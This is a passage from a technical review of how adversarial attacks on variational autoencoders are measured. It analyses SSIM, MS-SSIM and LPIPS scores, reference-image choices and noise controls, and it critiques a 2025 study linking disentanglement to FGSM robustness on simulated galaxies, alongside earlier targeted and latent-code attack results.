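The constants prevent division by zero in windows that are black or perfectly uniform. SSIM's predecessor, the universal quality index, had no such constants, as *MicroSSIM* (2024) recounts. The usual choices are $C_1=(0.01L)^2$, $C_2=(0.03L)^2$ and $C_3=C_2/2$, where $L$ is the range of possible pixel values. With this $C_3$, the contrast and structure factors combine and the score becomes

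$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2m_am_b+C_1)(2s_{ab}+C_2)}{(m_a^2+m_b^2+C_1)(s_a^2+s_b^2+C_2)}.$$

$L$ should be 255 for 8-bit images and 1 for pixels between 0 and 1. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) points out that these settings give the same result for the same image. On the 0 to 1 scale, $C_1$ is 0.0001 and $C_2$ is 0.0009. If $L$ is left at 255 on that scale, the constants far outweigh the patch's means and variances. A patch with mean 0.5 and variance 0.04 then scores 0.997 against its own negative, when the correct score is −0.98.

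The standard window is 11 × 11 pixels, with Gaussian weights that give the centre the most influence. The score for a whole image is the average over all window positions, and *DSSIM* (2022) notes that it equals 1 only if the images are identical.

Software packages that compute structural similarity differ in the shape of the window, whether they shrink the image first, and how they treat the borders. Venkataramanan and colleagues call the resulting measure a "bendable ruler". Borders matter most for small images. An 11 × 11 window fits entirely inside a 28 × 28 image at only 324 of the 784 pixel positions. Some packages average over only these positions, while others pad the image and include the other 460, many of which are blank if the image shows a handwritten digit.

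### Noise alone lowers the score

If two windows have the same mean brightness, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{s_a^2+s_b^2+C_2}.$$

SSIM measures error relative to the contrast in the window, so the same error lowers the score far more in a plain region than in a busy one.

To see how much, take a patch with variance $s^2$ and add ε or −ε to each pixel at random. The noise has mean zero and variance $\varepsilon^2$, so the noisy copy has variance $s^2+\varepsilon^2$ and its covariance with the original is still $s^2$. Ignoring chance variation within the window, the score is

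$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2s^2+C_2}{2s^2+\varepsilon^2+C_2}.$$

At ε = 0.05, a textured patch with variance 0.04 has a structural similarity of about 0.97, while a flat dark patch with every pixel at 0.1 scores about 0.26. The squared error is 0.0025 for both patches.

| ε | Flat patch | Textured patch | Image with 80% flat windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | >0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 0.69 | >0.99 | 0.75 |
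| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.24 |

Clipping makes a black background more sensitive still. It removes the half of the changes that would take a pixel below zero, and the rest raise the average brightness. At ε = 0.05 the score falls to about 0.08, compared with about 0.59 for the same noise on a white background, clipped at 1. The difference comes from the luminance factor, which responds to relative changes in brightness.

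Venkataramanan and colleagues defend this behaviour as a match for human vision. By Weber's law, the smallest change in brightness a person can notice is roughly proportional to the brightness already there. *Understanding SSIM* objects that the law describes a stimulus against its background within one image, not a comparison between two images. Its example is a black image and one at 2/255, which are hard to tell apart but get a low score (0.62 by the formula), while a white image and one at 253/255 score almost 1. The objection applies to handwritten digits and other images with large empty areas. If a decoder raises a black background to just 0.02, the background scores 0.20, however well the decoder reconstructs the object.

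Multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM) is less sensitive to fine noise than single-scale SSIM. It computes the contrast and structure factors at five resolutions, halving the image's width and height each time, and the luminance factor only at the coarsest. It then raises each factor to a fixed power and multiplies the results. Averaging neighbouring pixels to shrink the image also reduces independent noise. With the usual exponents and 2 × 2 averaging, the flat patch at ε = 0.05 scores about 0.76, up from 0.26.

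MS-SSIM is hard to apply to the small images common in this field, because an 11 × 11 window fits inside the coarsest version only if the original is at least 176 pixels wide and high. Kuzina and colleagues used MS-SSIM on the 28 × 28 clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, so they must have used padding, a smaller window or fewer scales. A strong attack can also make the structure factor negative by swapping light and dark regions. *Understanding SSIM* warns that raising a negative number to a fractional power gives a complex number, which ordinary software returns as an undefined value.

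### Which two images to compare

An attack gives four images to compare: the clean input, the perturbed input and the reconstruction of each. The image from the last column of the table above can illustrate what the different comparisons measure. Its flat background has brightness 0.1 and fills 80% of the windows. A textured object with mean brightness 0.5 and variance 0.04 fills the rest. The perturbation is random noise with ε = 0.05.

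Of three hypothetical autoencoders, the denoiser outputs the exact clean image, the copier reproduces its noisy input, and the blank model always outputs plain background.

| Comparison | What it measures | Denoiser | Copier | Blank model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked reconstruction and clean input | Total error, including error present before the attack | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Attacked reconstruction and perturbed input | How closely the model reproduces what it received | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
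| Attacked reconstruction and clean reconstruction | How much the output changed | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Perturbed input and clean input | How much the attacker changed the image | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Using the perturbed input as the reference lowers the denoiser's score from 1 to 0.41, even though its reconstruction stays perfect. This misleading drop is larger for images with more empty background. Comparing with the perturbed input is still appropriate for a novelty detector, but when two people exchange latent codes, it ranks the denoiser and the copier in the wrong order.

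The clean input is a better reference for the people exchanging codes, but the blank model scores 0.80 against it even though its output omits the object. The blank model also scores a perfect 1 against its own clean reconstruction, as Kim and Mnih's empty code would, so no single comparison measures both accuracy and stability.

A good approach, used by Kuzina and colleagues, is to compute the MS-SSIM between the clean and perturbed inputs, and separately between their reconstructions. In a successful attack, the first score is close to 1 and the second is low. The first score shows whether the attacker kept the change to the input small. Without it, readers could mistake the effect of a badly damaged input for a vulnerability in the model.

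For targeted attacks, they also compared the attacked reconstruction with the target image's reconstruction. Comparing it with the target image itself would count details the model can't reproduce against the attack. In 2021 they ran an optimised attack on the multi-level NVAE, using celebrity photographs. When they attacked only the top level of the code, the clean and attacked inputs had a similarity of 0.99 and their reconstructions 0.25, while the attacked reconstruction and the target's had a similarity of 0.51. When they attacked eight levels, these similarities were 0.99, 0.46 and 0.42, so the attacked reconstruction was slightly closer to the clean reconstruction than to the target's.

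These scores don't measure how well a model reconstructs clean images. The experimenter could measure that by comparing each clean input with its reconstruction, and could identify the blank model by scoring the object separately from the background in that comparison.

Readers can interpret a similarity curve only if the paper specifies which images the reconstructions are compared with. Ganguli and colleagues, for instance, compare attacked reconstructions with "the input images", which could mean the clean images or the perturbed ones.

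### Reading a curve of SSIM against ε

At ε = 0, structural similarity measured against an input gives the model's ordinary reconstruction quality, while similarity measured against the clean reconstruction is 1 for every model, apart from any sampling noise.

A model that blurs everything starts with low structural similarity, which may fall very little as the perturbation grows. Suppose a sharp model reproduces a textured patch perfectly, and an attack adds an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its output. A blurry model shrinks both the pattern and the error to a quarter of their amplitude.

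| Measure | Sharp model | Blurry model |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM, clean reconstruction and clean input | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| SSIM, attacked reconstruction and clean input | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| SSIM, attacked and clean reconstructions | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Squared error between the two reconstructions | 0.0100 | 0.0006 |

Measured against the clean input, the sharp model's SSIM falls by 0.11 and the blurry model's by less than 0.01, but the sharp model still scores far higher after the attack. When each model's reconstructions before and after the attack are compared, squared error makes the blurry model look sixteen times as stable. SSIM makes the two look almost equally stable because it measures the error relative to the remaining contrast. This correction matters for a β-VAE, since a larger β tends to blur the reconstructions, but it fails when the output has so little contrast that $C_2$ dominates,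 as with the blank model.

The slope also depends on the images. In the noise example, the score falls slowly at first because the drop is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ for small $\varepsilon$, then falls more steeply, and finally levels off. It reaches one half when $\varepsilon$ equals $\sqrt{2s^2+C_2}$, which is 0.03 for the flat patch and about 0.28 for the textured one. A steep early drop may therefore come from empty backgrounds. Two models' slopes are comparable only on the same images with the same SSIM settings.

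Some researchers summarise a curve by the area under it. When the clean input is the reference, this area depends mostly on where the curve starts. In the example above, the sharp model's area is about twice the blurry model's, although the sharp model loses more similarity. If the area between the curve and its starting level is used instead, the blurry model ranks as more robust.

In 2018, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a more careful area measure for targeted attacks. They repeated each attack with 51 different trade-offs between changing the input less and bringing the reconstruction closer to the target, then plotted the distance between the attacked reconstruction and the target against the size of the change to the input. They rescaled the plot using limits specific to each model and image pair. The vertical axis runs from the distance between the target and the model's own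 reconstruction of it, at the bottom, to the distance between the reconstruction and the target before the attack, at the top. The right-hand edge of the plot is the distance between the original image and the target. An area under the curve close to 1 means the model resisted the attack.

This rescaling prevents a useless model from getting a perfect score. The blank model's output is equally far from the target whether the model receives the original or the target, so the top and bottom of its scale coincide and the area is undefined. The method used Euclidean distance and needs a target, so it doesn't apply directly to an untargeted SSIM curve.

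In 2023, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* adapted the idea to attacks on the latent code, measuring the area between the SSIM curve and a fixed line at 0.4. As long as no curve crosses this line, moving it changes every model's area by the same amount. The models' ranking stays the same, but the percentage differences between them change, so a claim such as "20% more robust" depends partly on where the line is.

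### Random noise as a control

A falling curve doesn't by itself show that FGSM found a weakness, since any change to the input may alter the reconstruction. A second curve serves as a control, using random noise that adds ε or −ε to each pixel with equal probability. The experimenter should clip the noise in the same way, use the same reference image and average over several draws. The gap between the curves measures how much more FGSM lowers structural similarity than random noise of the same size.

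The two-pixel autoencoder from the previous section shows why this is necessary. At ε = 0.1, the FGSM perturbation for the moving-target loss shifts the code by 0.02. Random noise shifts it by 0.14 when both pixels get the same sign and by 0.02 when they get opposite signs, and the two cases are equally likely. The average squared distance between the clean and attacked reconstructions is 0.01 for random noise and 0.0004 for FGSM. The distance is 25 times larger for random noise because FGSM was increasing the moving-target loss instead of this distance.

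If the FGSM and control curves coincide, the model may have no direction to which it is especially sensitive, or the attack may have failed to find one. The control can't distinguish these cases. A lower FGSM curve is informative only if the comparison involves the model's output. If the reference is the perturbed input, a gap may reflect the pattern of the perturbation, because neighbouring pixels in an FGSM perturbation can share a sign. Adding 0.05 to every pixel of the flat patch at brightness 0.1 gives an SSIM of about 0.92, while choosing each pixel's sign at random gives 0.26.

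### Where SSIM, squared error and LPIPS disagree

SSIM and squared error are closely related. *Understanding SSIM* reviews earlier work that compared SSIM without its constants to squared error computed over the same windows. Across a range of images, one measure accounted for 93% to 100% of the variation in the other. The two measures differ most when contrast varies between regions or when an image's brightness shifts.

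Changes with the same squared error can have different SSIM scores. In a patch with mean 0.5 and variance 0.04, raising every pixel by 0.1 gives an SSIM of 0.98, adding random noise of ±0.1 gives 0.89, and halving the contrast gives 0.80, though all three have a squared error of 0.01. The 2004 paper that introduced SSIM showed the same effect by distorting a photograph of a boat in five ways with equal squared error. The scores ranged from 0.69 for heavy compression to 0.99 for a uniform change in brightness.

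SSIM is also very sensitive to small shifts. *Understanding SSIM* compares a fine black-and-white checkerboard with its inverse, which is the same pattern shifted by one pixel. The score is −0.996, although a viewer may not be able to tell the two apart. An attack on a disentangled code could move an object slightly by changing only its position dimension, and SSIM might fall as far as if the object had lost its shape. *MicroSSIM* mentions a variant based on complex wavelets that reduces the penalty for small shifts and rotations.

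Conversely, an attack could turn one object into another with a similar outline and leave much of the SSIM score intact. The evidence that SSIM agrees with human judgement doesn't cover this case. The two databases that Venkataramanan and colleagues use contain people's ratings of thousands of photographs with distortions such as compression, blur, noise and transmission errors, but none that replaces one object with another.

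Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network trained to classify photographs and measures the difference between the network's internal responses. A higher LPIPS means the images are less alike, so its curve rises as an attack gets stronger. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* reports both LPIPS and SSIM, favouring LPIPS for subtle aspects of human perception and SSIM for structural content.

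In that 2023 study, SSIM and LPIPS ranked three VAEs with different training penalties in the same order on handwritten digits, but in opposite orders on celebrity photographs. On the photographs, the SSIM areas were 0.433, 0.435 and 0.438, with the highest meaning the most robust, and the corresponding LPIPS areas were 0.134, 0.122 and 0.115. The SSIM differences are too small to support a ranking without repeated training runs, but if a paper had reported only one measure, the VAE it named most robust could have depended on which measure it used.

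LPIPS and SSIM disagreed more when the same study trained a VAE's decoder on attacked codes. This model was clearly more robust than the ordinary one by LPIPS, but by SSIM it was better under weak attacks and worse under strong ones. The study attributed the SSIM result to training on weak attacks only, but that doesn't explain why the model still scored better on LPIPS.

LPIPS may be less suitable for digits or simulated galaxies, since its network was trained on ordinary photographs. An input perturbation could also cause errors in that network, as it can in a classifier, so a person might not see the change even when the LPIPS between the clean and perturbed inputs is high.

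## A 2025 experiment on simulated galaxies that tests disentanglement and FGSM together

Ganguli and colleagues measured disentanglement and resistance to FGSM in the same models. Their paper, published in *Machine Learning* in 2025, introduces a VAE called Aux-VAE and compares it with a β-VAE and an earlier model, IDVAE. The β-VAE had the lowest disentanglement score and was the least robust to the attack, which they attribute to its poor disentanglement. But they cover the attack in only one paragraph of an appendix, and the three models differ in much more than disentanglement.

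### The galaxies

Astronomers often know some of a galaxy's physical properties from separate measurements, but not everything that affects its image. To imitate this, Ganguli and colleagues simulated 16,384 greyscale images of 33 × 33 pixels, each with one galaxy in the centre. They varied five factors:

- brightness
- radius, from 0.1 to 1 arcsecond
- two components of gravitational shear, the stretching of a galaxy's image by the gravity of matter in front of it (one component stretches it horizontally or vertically, the other diagonally)
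- blur, the width over which the telescope and the atmosphere spread a single point of light

They rescaled each factor to run from 0 to 1. Their sampling method spreads each factor's values evenly over that range and keeps the factors nearly independent, whereas larger real galaxies tend to be brighter.

All the models have ten latent dimensions. The β-VAE learns from the images alone, while IDVAE and Aux-VAE also learn from known factor values. Ganguli and colleagues trained these two models in three cases, supplying all five factors in Case 1, only the radius and the two shears in Case 2, and only brightness and blur in Case 3. Case 3 is the hardest because the model must infer the galaxy's size and shape without being given their values.

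### How each model learns its code

The β-VAE uses the standard Gaussian prior in every dimension. Ganguli and colleagues tried β values of 1, 5, 10 and 20 on the galaxies and chose 10.

IDVAE, short for identifiable double VAE, comes from Mita, Filippone and Michiardi (2020), in *An Identifiable Double VAE For Disentangled Representations*. It consists of two VAEs. The first encodes the supplied factors $u$ as a distribution over codes and decodes the codes back into factors. The second encodes and decodes images, and for each image it uses the first VAE's distribution as its prior. It maximises

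$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,u)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(q(z|x,u)\,\|\,p(z|u)).$$

Two galaxies with different radii therefore have different priors. This gets around the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which shows that unlabelled images aren't enough to tell a disentangled code from a scrambled one. If the prior changes with known factors, and some further conditions hold, the only other codes that fit equally well are the same code with its dimensions reordered or rescaled. Models with this property are called "identifiable". Ganguli and colleagues object that the supplied factors jointly determine the prior of every dimension, which may still leave the dimensions mixed.

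Aux-VAE ties particular dimensions to particular factors. If there are $d$ supplied factors, the first $d$ latent dimensions get one factor each, and the remaining dimensions are free to encode whatever else the decoder needs. The prior is

$$p(z|u)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}\mathcal N\!\left(z_j;\,u_j,\tfrac1n\right)\prod_{j=d+1}^{10}\mathcal N(z_j;\,0,1),$$

where $n$ is the number of images. Take a galaxy with a radius of 0.55 arcseconds, halfway along the range. Its rescaled radius is 0.5, so the prior for the radius dimension is centred on 0.5. With 16,384 images, the standard deviation of that prior is 1/128, or about 0.008. If the encoder outputs a mean of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the KL term rises by about 20, before any multiplication by β. In a free dimension, a mean of 0.05 instead of 0 would add about 0.001. For the supplied factors, then, the prior works much like the target in a regression.

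Three further penalties with the same aim encourage a strong correlation between each supplied factor and its own dimension, and discourage correlations between that factor and the other tied dimensions, or between any supplied factor and the free ones. They also use powers of the variables to catch some nonlinear relationships. For example, if the radius is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a dimension that encodes its squared distance from 0.5 has no correlation with the radius, but a correlation of 0.25 with the radius squared. Aux-VAE doesn't penalize dependence among the free dimensions, because Ganguli and colleagues wanted these to preserve the quality of the reconstruction.

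Aux-VAE needs the factor values only for training. Its encoder takes only the image as input, while the encoder in IDVAE's formula takes both the image and the factors.

### Scoring the codes

Ganguli and colleagues propose a disentanglement score of their own, the linear disentanglement score (LDS). For each supplied factor, it divides the strongest correlation with any latent dimension by the sum of the correlations with all of them, then averages over the factors:

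$$\mathrm{LDS}=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\max_l|\mathrm{Corr}(u_j,z_l)|}{\sum_l|\mathrm{Corr}(u_j,z_l)|}.$$

If the radius has a correlation of 0.9 with one dimension, 0.1 with two others and 0 with the rest, it contributes 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. The lowest possible score with ten dimensions is 0.1.

The published formula leaves out the absolute value in the numerator and sums over only $d$ dimensions in the denominator. This is probably a mistake, since the stated range of the score holds only for the version above. If the code follows the published formula, a dimension that encodes the radius perfectly but in reverse gets no credit. That would penalize the β-VAE, which can encode the radius in either direction, but not Aux-VAE, whose prior fixes the direction.

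They also report the separated attribute predictability (SAP) score, which Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan introduced in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017). The score is the difference in accuracy between the two latent dimensions that best predict a factor on their own, averaged over all factors. For a continuous factor, accuracy is the share of its variance that a linear regression explains. In the radius example, this is 0.81 for the best dimension and 0.01 for the next, a difference of 0.80. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* uses a linear classifier instead of a regression, so SAP values from different papers may not be comparable.

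| Model | Factors supplied | LDS | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | None | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| IDVAE, Case 1 | All five | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| IDVAE, Case 2 | Radius, both shears | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| IDVAE, Case 3 | Brightness, blur | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Aux-VAE, Case 1 | All five | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Aux-VAE, Case 2 | Radius, both shears | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Aux-VAE, Case 3 | Brightness, blur | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Aux-VAE has an advantage on LDS because its training penalties use the same kind of correlation as LDS. But every Aux-VAE also scores higher than every IDVAE on SAP, which isn't directly part of Aux-VAE's training loss, and every IDVAE scores higher than the β-VAE.

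*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) points out that SAP measures whether each factor affects only one dimension, not whether each dimension follows only one factor, which is what disentanglement usually means. Ganguli and colleagues present LDS as an improvement, but it has the same gap. Suppose one dimension encodes the sum of radius and brightness, and no other dimension correlates with either. All of each factor's correlation is then in that one dimension, so LDS is a perfect 1 even though the dimension mixes the two factors. SAP is lower, at 0.5. A model that reconstructs galaxies accurately is less likely to get such high scores, because it must also encode how the two factors differ. If it uses a second dimension for their difference, LDS falls to 0.5 and SAP to 0.

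### The attack and its result

Ganguli and colleagues attacked the models with FGSM at several perturbation sizes (ε). They computed the SSIM between the input and the attacked reconstruction for 1,000 test images and show the results in boxplots for each ε. They describe the differences between the models in words and don't give a table of SSIM values.

SSIM fell for every model as ε grew. The β-VAE was the most vulnerable, and IDVAE and Aux-VAE were more robust. In Case 3, however, IDVAE and Aux-VAE did relatively poorly, which Ganguli and colleagues take as a sign that robustness requires comprehensive information about the factors.

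Poor reconstruction before the attack doesn't seem to explain the β-VAE's result. On clean images, Aux-VAE was about as accurate as the β-VAE in all three cases. IDVAE was also similar overall, but it became noticeably less accurate from Case 1 to Case 3. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the missing factors and the lack of free dimensions to compensate for them. Some of IDVAE's low SSIM under attack in Case 3 may therefore come from ordinary reconstruction error.

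### Whether robustness follows the score

Within each method, lower LDS roughly corresponds to lower robustness. Both IDVAE and Aux-VAE have their lowest LDS in Case 3, where they were also weak under attack.

The agreement between disentanglement and robustness is much less convincing when different methods are compared. Aux-VAE in Case 3 has an LDS of 0.81, higher than IDVAE in any case and the third highest of the seven models. If robustness followed LDS, this model would be among the most robust, but Ganguli and colleagues single it out as relatively poor, along with an IDVAE model that has an LDS of 0.59. SAP fits even less well, because by that measure Aux-VAE is slightly more disentangled in Case 3 than in Case 1.

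Differences this small may not mean much. When Ganguli and colleagues trained Aux-VAE on the galaxies with 27 combinations of settings, its LDS ranged from 0.75 to 0.92. With the other settings fixed, raising the weight on one penalty from 0.1 to 1 and then to 2 changed the score from 0.86 to 0.75 and then to 0.85. That looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the penalty, and such variation could easily produce a gap of 0.07 between two cases.

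A better defence of the disentanglement explanation is that LDS averages only over the supplied factors. In Case 3 these are brightness and blur, so the model could mix radius and shear thoroughly in its eight free dimensions without lowering the score. If the three radius and shear factors each scored 0.48, the β-VAE's average, Aux-VAE's LDS over all five factors would be about 0.61, a little below IDVAE's in Case 1. Its weakness under attack would then be less surprising. But 0.48 is only a guess, and the argument implies that the published Case 3 score does not measure the disentanglement of the whole code.

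Another of their experiments suggests where the weakness might lie. They added Gaussian noise directly to the latent codes of 1,000 test images, first to the tied dimensions and then to the free ones, and measured the SSIM of the reconstructions. Noise in the free dimensions made no difference in Case 1 but caused a large drop in SSIM in Case 3. So in Case 3 the decoder depends heavily on the free dimensions, and an attacker who shifts them can ruin the reconstructed galaxy no matter how well the model separates brightness from blur.

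This would explain Aux-VAE's result in Case 3, but not what protects the model in Case 1, where the important dimensions are disentangled and also have known physical values as targets. Withholding the radius and shear removes both advantages at once, so comparing the cases can't separate the effect of disentanglement from that of supervision.

### Other explanations for the difference

IDVAE may have had an advantage over the other models. Its formula requires the encoder to receive the table of physical factors as well as the image, and an FGSM attack changes only the image. If Ganguli and colleagues supplied the factors at test time, the attack left part of the encoder's input unchanged. They don't say whether they did.

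In Case 1, if the simulator adds no random noise, the five factors determine the image completely, so an encoder that ignored the image could still produce a perfect code. Changing the pixels would then have no effect on the reconstruction. Ganguli and colleagues cite Kim, Liu and Wei (2023), who found that IDVAE's predecessor does sometimes disregard the image. In Case 3 the encoder would have to get the radius and shear from the pixels, which would expose it to attack. Access to the factors should therefore produce the same pattern that Ganguli and colleagues found for IDVAE, even if disentanglement had no effect. Mita and colleagues considered it impractical in many applications to have the factors for every image at test time, and proposed a variant for data in which only some images have them.

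This can't explain Aux-VAE's advantage over the β-VAE, since both encoders receive only the image. That makes it the more informative comparison, but it still has several problems:

- Aux-VAE learned from known factors and the β-VAE did not. An encoder with physical quantities as targets may respond to pixels differently from one without them, whether or not its dimensions are disentangled.
- The priors differ. Aux-VAE's tied dimensions have a prior standard deviation of about 0.008, so sampling adds very little noise to them. The β-VAE's prior has a standard deviation of 1, and a β of 10 pushes the encoder towards it. If the test used sampled codes, this noise could affect both the attack and the measured damage.
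- Aux-VAE used a β of 5 and the β-VAE a β of 10. The choice of 5 was not clearly the best one even for Aux-VAE: with a β of 20 and both penalty weights at 0.1, it had a lower reconstruction error and a higher LDS than with the chosen settings.
- Ganguli and colleagues took the β-VAE's architecture from its own public code and designed Aux-VAE's separately, so the networks may also differ in size and layers.

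An experimenter could isolate the effect of disentanglement by training a second Aux-VAE on mixed targets. For instance, one tied dimension would get the scaled sum of radius and brightness, and another their difference. The supervision, the width of the prior, the architecture and β would stay the same, but the code would be entangled. If this model resisted FGSM as well as the original did, the protection would have to come from something other than disentanglement.

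The attack results are also hard to interpret because Ganguli and colleagues specify neither the attack's loss nor the reference image for SSIM. If they used each model's full training loss, the attack differed even among the three versions of Aux-VAE, because the KL term contains the supplied factors. The reference image matters because the chosen Aux-VAE had a mean squared error of only 0.000018 on clean images, which is a root-mean-square error of about 0.004 per pixel. If the reference was the perturbed input, a perturbation of ε = 0.01 could affect SSIM more than the model's own error.

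Ganguli and colleagues report no random-noise control and no stronger attack. For the attack, they also don't report the repeated training runs that Lang and colleagues recommend, and their boxplots over 1,000 images show only how much the damage varies from image to image. They tested the attack only on the galaxies, although they had trained all three methods on the shapes data and on images of cars too. The β-VAE's LDS was much lower on those two datasets, at 0.26 and 0.21.

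### The earlier evidence from classifiers

Ganguli and colleagues state in their introduction that disentanglement improves robustness to adversarial attacks, citing *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021). All the results in that paper are classifier accuracies. Its method includes a decoder, but the decoder rebuilds an internal representation of the image rather than the image itself.

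It also uses "disentangled" in another sense. Yang and colleagues split the representation into two parts, rather than trying to give each dimension a single factor of variation. One part has the information needed to identify the class, and only this part goes to the classifier. The other captures whether the image is clean or attacked.

To check the split, they recombined parts from clean and attacked handwritten digits and passed the result to an ordinary classifier fine-tuned on such combinations. Accuracy was 99.0% when only the class part came from an attacked image and 95.8% when only the other part did, so most of the attack's effect was in the part that the defence discards.

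Yang and colleagues trained their network on adversarial inputs and compared it with standard adversarial training and TRADES, which also do this. TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. The 2021 accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were as follows.

| Training method | Clean images | FGSM | 100-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 37.2% | 0.0% |
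| Standard adversarial training | 86.5% | 55.9% | 45.0% |
| TRADES | 84.7% | 60.3% | 50.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | 85.8% | 62.8% | 52.2% |

The method that splits the representation was the most robust, but it beat TRADES by only about two percentage points, so most of the improvement over ordinary training was available without the split. The ordinary classifier still classified 37.2% of images correctly under FGSM but none under the 100-step attack, so a model can look partly robust under FGSM and have no resistance to a stronger attack.

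They tested the split more directly by removing the training term that keeps the two parts independent. Without it, accuracy on handwritten digits under the 100-step attack fell from 96.8% to 96.3%. Under the same attack, standard adversarial training reached 95.3% and ordinary training reached 0.3%.

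## Stronger attacks on reconstructions, and what a single gradient step can miss

Ganguli and colleagues attacked their galaxy models only with FGSM. Most researchers who attack VAEs use an optimised attack, which adjusts the perturbation over many steps. This takes more computation but can find damage that FGSM misses. If FGSM misses more damage in some models than in others, the resulting robustness ranking can also be wrong.

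### Steering the code towards a target

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to make a VAE reconstruct one image as another. They began by reducing the difference between the reconstruction and the target image, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They then attacked the latent code, choosing the perturbation δ that minimises

$$D_{KL}\big(q(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,q(z|x_t)\big) + C\lVert\delta\rVert,$$

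where $x_t$ is the target image. The only fixed limit on δ is that every pixel must stay in its valid range. The constant $C$ sets the cost of changing the input, so a small $C$ allows a large perturbation. They ran the attack with 100 values of $C$ for each of 25 image pairs and plotted the distance from the reconstruction to the target against the size of the perturbation.

Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstructions almost unchanged. Larger ones moved the output towards the target in rough proportion to their size, until its latent code matched the target's. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders, and models of handwritten digits were much more resistant than models of house numbers.

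Classifiers seemed to behave differently, because the probability of the wrong class jumped suddenly as the perturbation grew. But Tabacof and his colleagues found the same steady change in the logits, the numbers a classifier converts into probabilities. With two classes, raising the difference between the logits from −2 to 2 raises the probability of the second class from 12% to 88%, while raising it from 2 to 6 adds only another 12 percentage points. So autoencoders seem more robust partly because their output is measured on a scale without such a jump.

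Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues compared this latent attack with one that minimises the distance between the reconstruction and the target image, using the same penalty on the perturbation. They measured success by the rescaled area described earlier, where 1 means the model fully resisted the attack. They tested two ordinary VAEs and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds an image in several steps and can use attention to work on one small window at a time. Their 2018 averages over three datasets were as follows.

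| Model | Resistance to latent attack | Resistance to output attack |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 0.95 | 0.47 |

Under the latent attack, DRAW without attention looks three times as resistant as the fully connected VAE, but this advantage disappears under the output attack. Both columns use the same measure of damage, so the latent attack must have missed perturbations that would have worked. Gondim-Ribeiro and his colleagues concluded that recurrence and attention both make DRAW more resistant. The output attack results support this only for the full model. Without attention, going from one step to 16 changed the score from 0.27 to 0.26.

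They also found that none of their attacks could reproduce the target convincingly without visibly changing the input. The 2021 attack on NVAE by Kuzina and colleagues barely changed the input, but its reconstructions only partly resembled the targets.

### Attacking the output or the code

The better place to attack also depends on the data. In 2017, Kos and colleagues ran three optimised attacks on a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with a network that classifies images as real or generated. The first attack reduced the distance between the code and the target's code. The second used the VAE loss to bring the reconstruction close to the target's reconstruction, and the third made a classifier attached to the code misclassify the input. All three penalised the squared or absolute size of the change to the input instead of limiting it to a fixed ε.

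To measure success automatically, they encoded the attacked reconstruction again and used the classifier to check which digit it showed. This check matters because the classifier attack changed the predicted digit almost every time, but many of the reconstructions didn't show the digit the attacker wanted.

The latent and output attacks worked about equally well on handwritten digits. On house numbers, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 from the output attack. On faces, the output attack worked better. The latent attack was faster because it doesn't run the decoder. It took 236 seconds to produce 1,000 attacked digits, while the output attack took 734.

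### Pushing as far as possible from the clean code

A maximum-damage attack pushes the reconstruction, or the code as a substitute, as far as possible from its clean value, without aiming for a target. Kos and colleagues tried this on the code, but they only penalized the perturbation, so the distance from the clean code could keep growing, and the attack usually failed to produce a reasonable image. A firm limit on the perturbation solves this problem.

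Kuzina and colleagues set such a limit in 2021, capping the perturbation's norm at 1. Their untargeted attack maximises the linear approximation $\lVert J_\mu\delta\rVert^2$ introduced earlier, and their targeted attack minimises a symmetric KL divergence between the codes of the altered and target images. If the norm is Euclidean, an FGSM perturbation of a 28 × 28 image reaches the same limit at ε = 0.036, but the optimised attack can concentrate its change on a few pixels, which FGSM can't do.

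They measured success by both the change in the code and MS-SSIM, and the two can give conflicting results. When they attacked eight levels of NVAE's code instead of one, the divergence between the clean and attacked codes rose from 270 to 803, but the reconstructions changed less.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, limited the maximum change per pixel, as FGSM does. They maximised the distance between the latent distributions of the clean and altered images and measured success by the distance between the two reconstructions. They normalised each altered image before encoding it, so the attack couldn't rely on a change that normalisation would undo.

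They attacked 60 celebrity photographs from each of four groups defined by age and gender. For the ordinary VAE, the reconstructions of older people moved furthest, and older women had the highest median. Reconstructing the clean image well didn't guarantee robustness. The reconstructions of some faces with a clean loss of 0.02 to 0.03 moved by 0.2 or more, while those of others with a loss of 0.05 to 0.06 moved by at most 0.125. Two models with the same average damage may therefore fail on different images.

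### How one gradient step falls short

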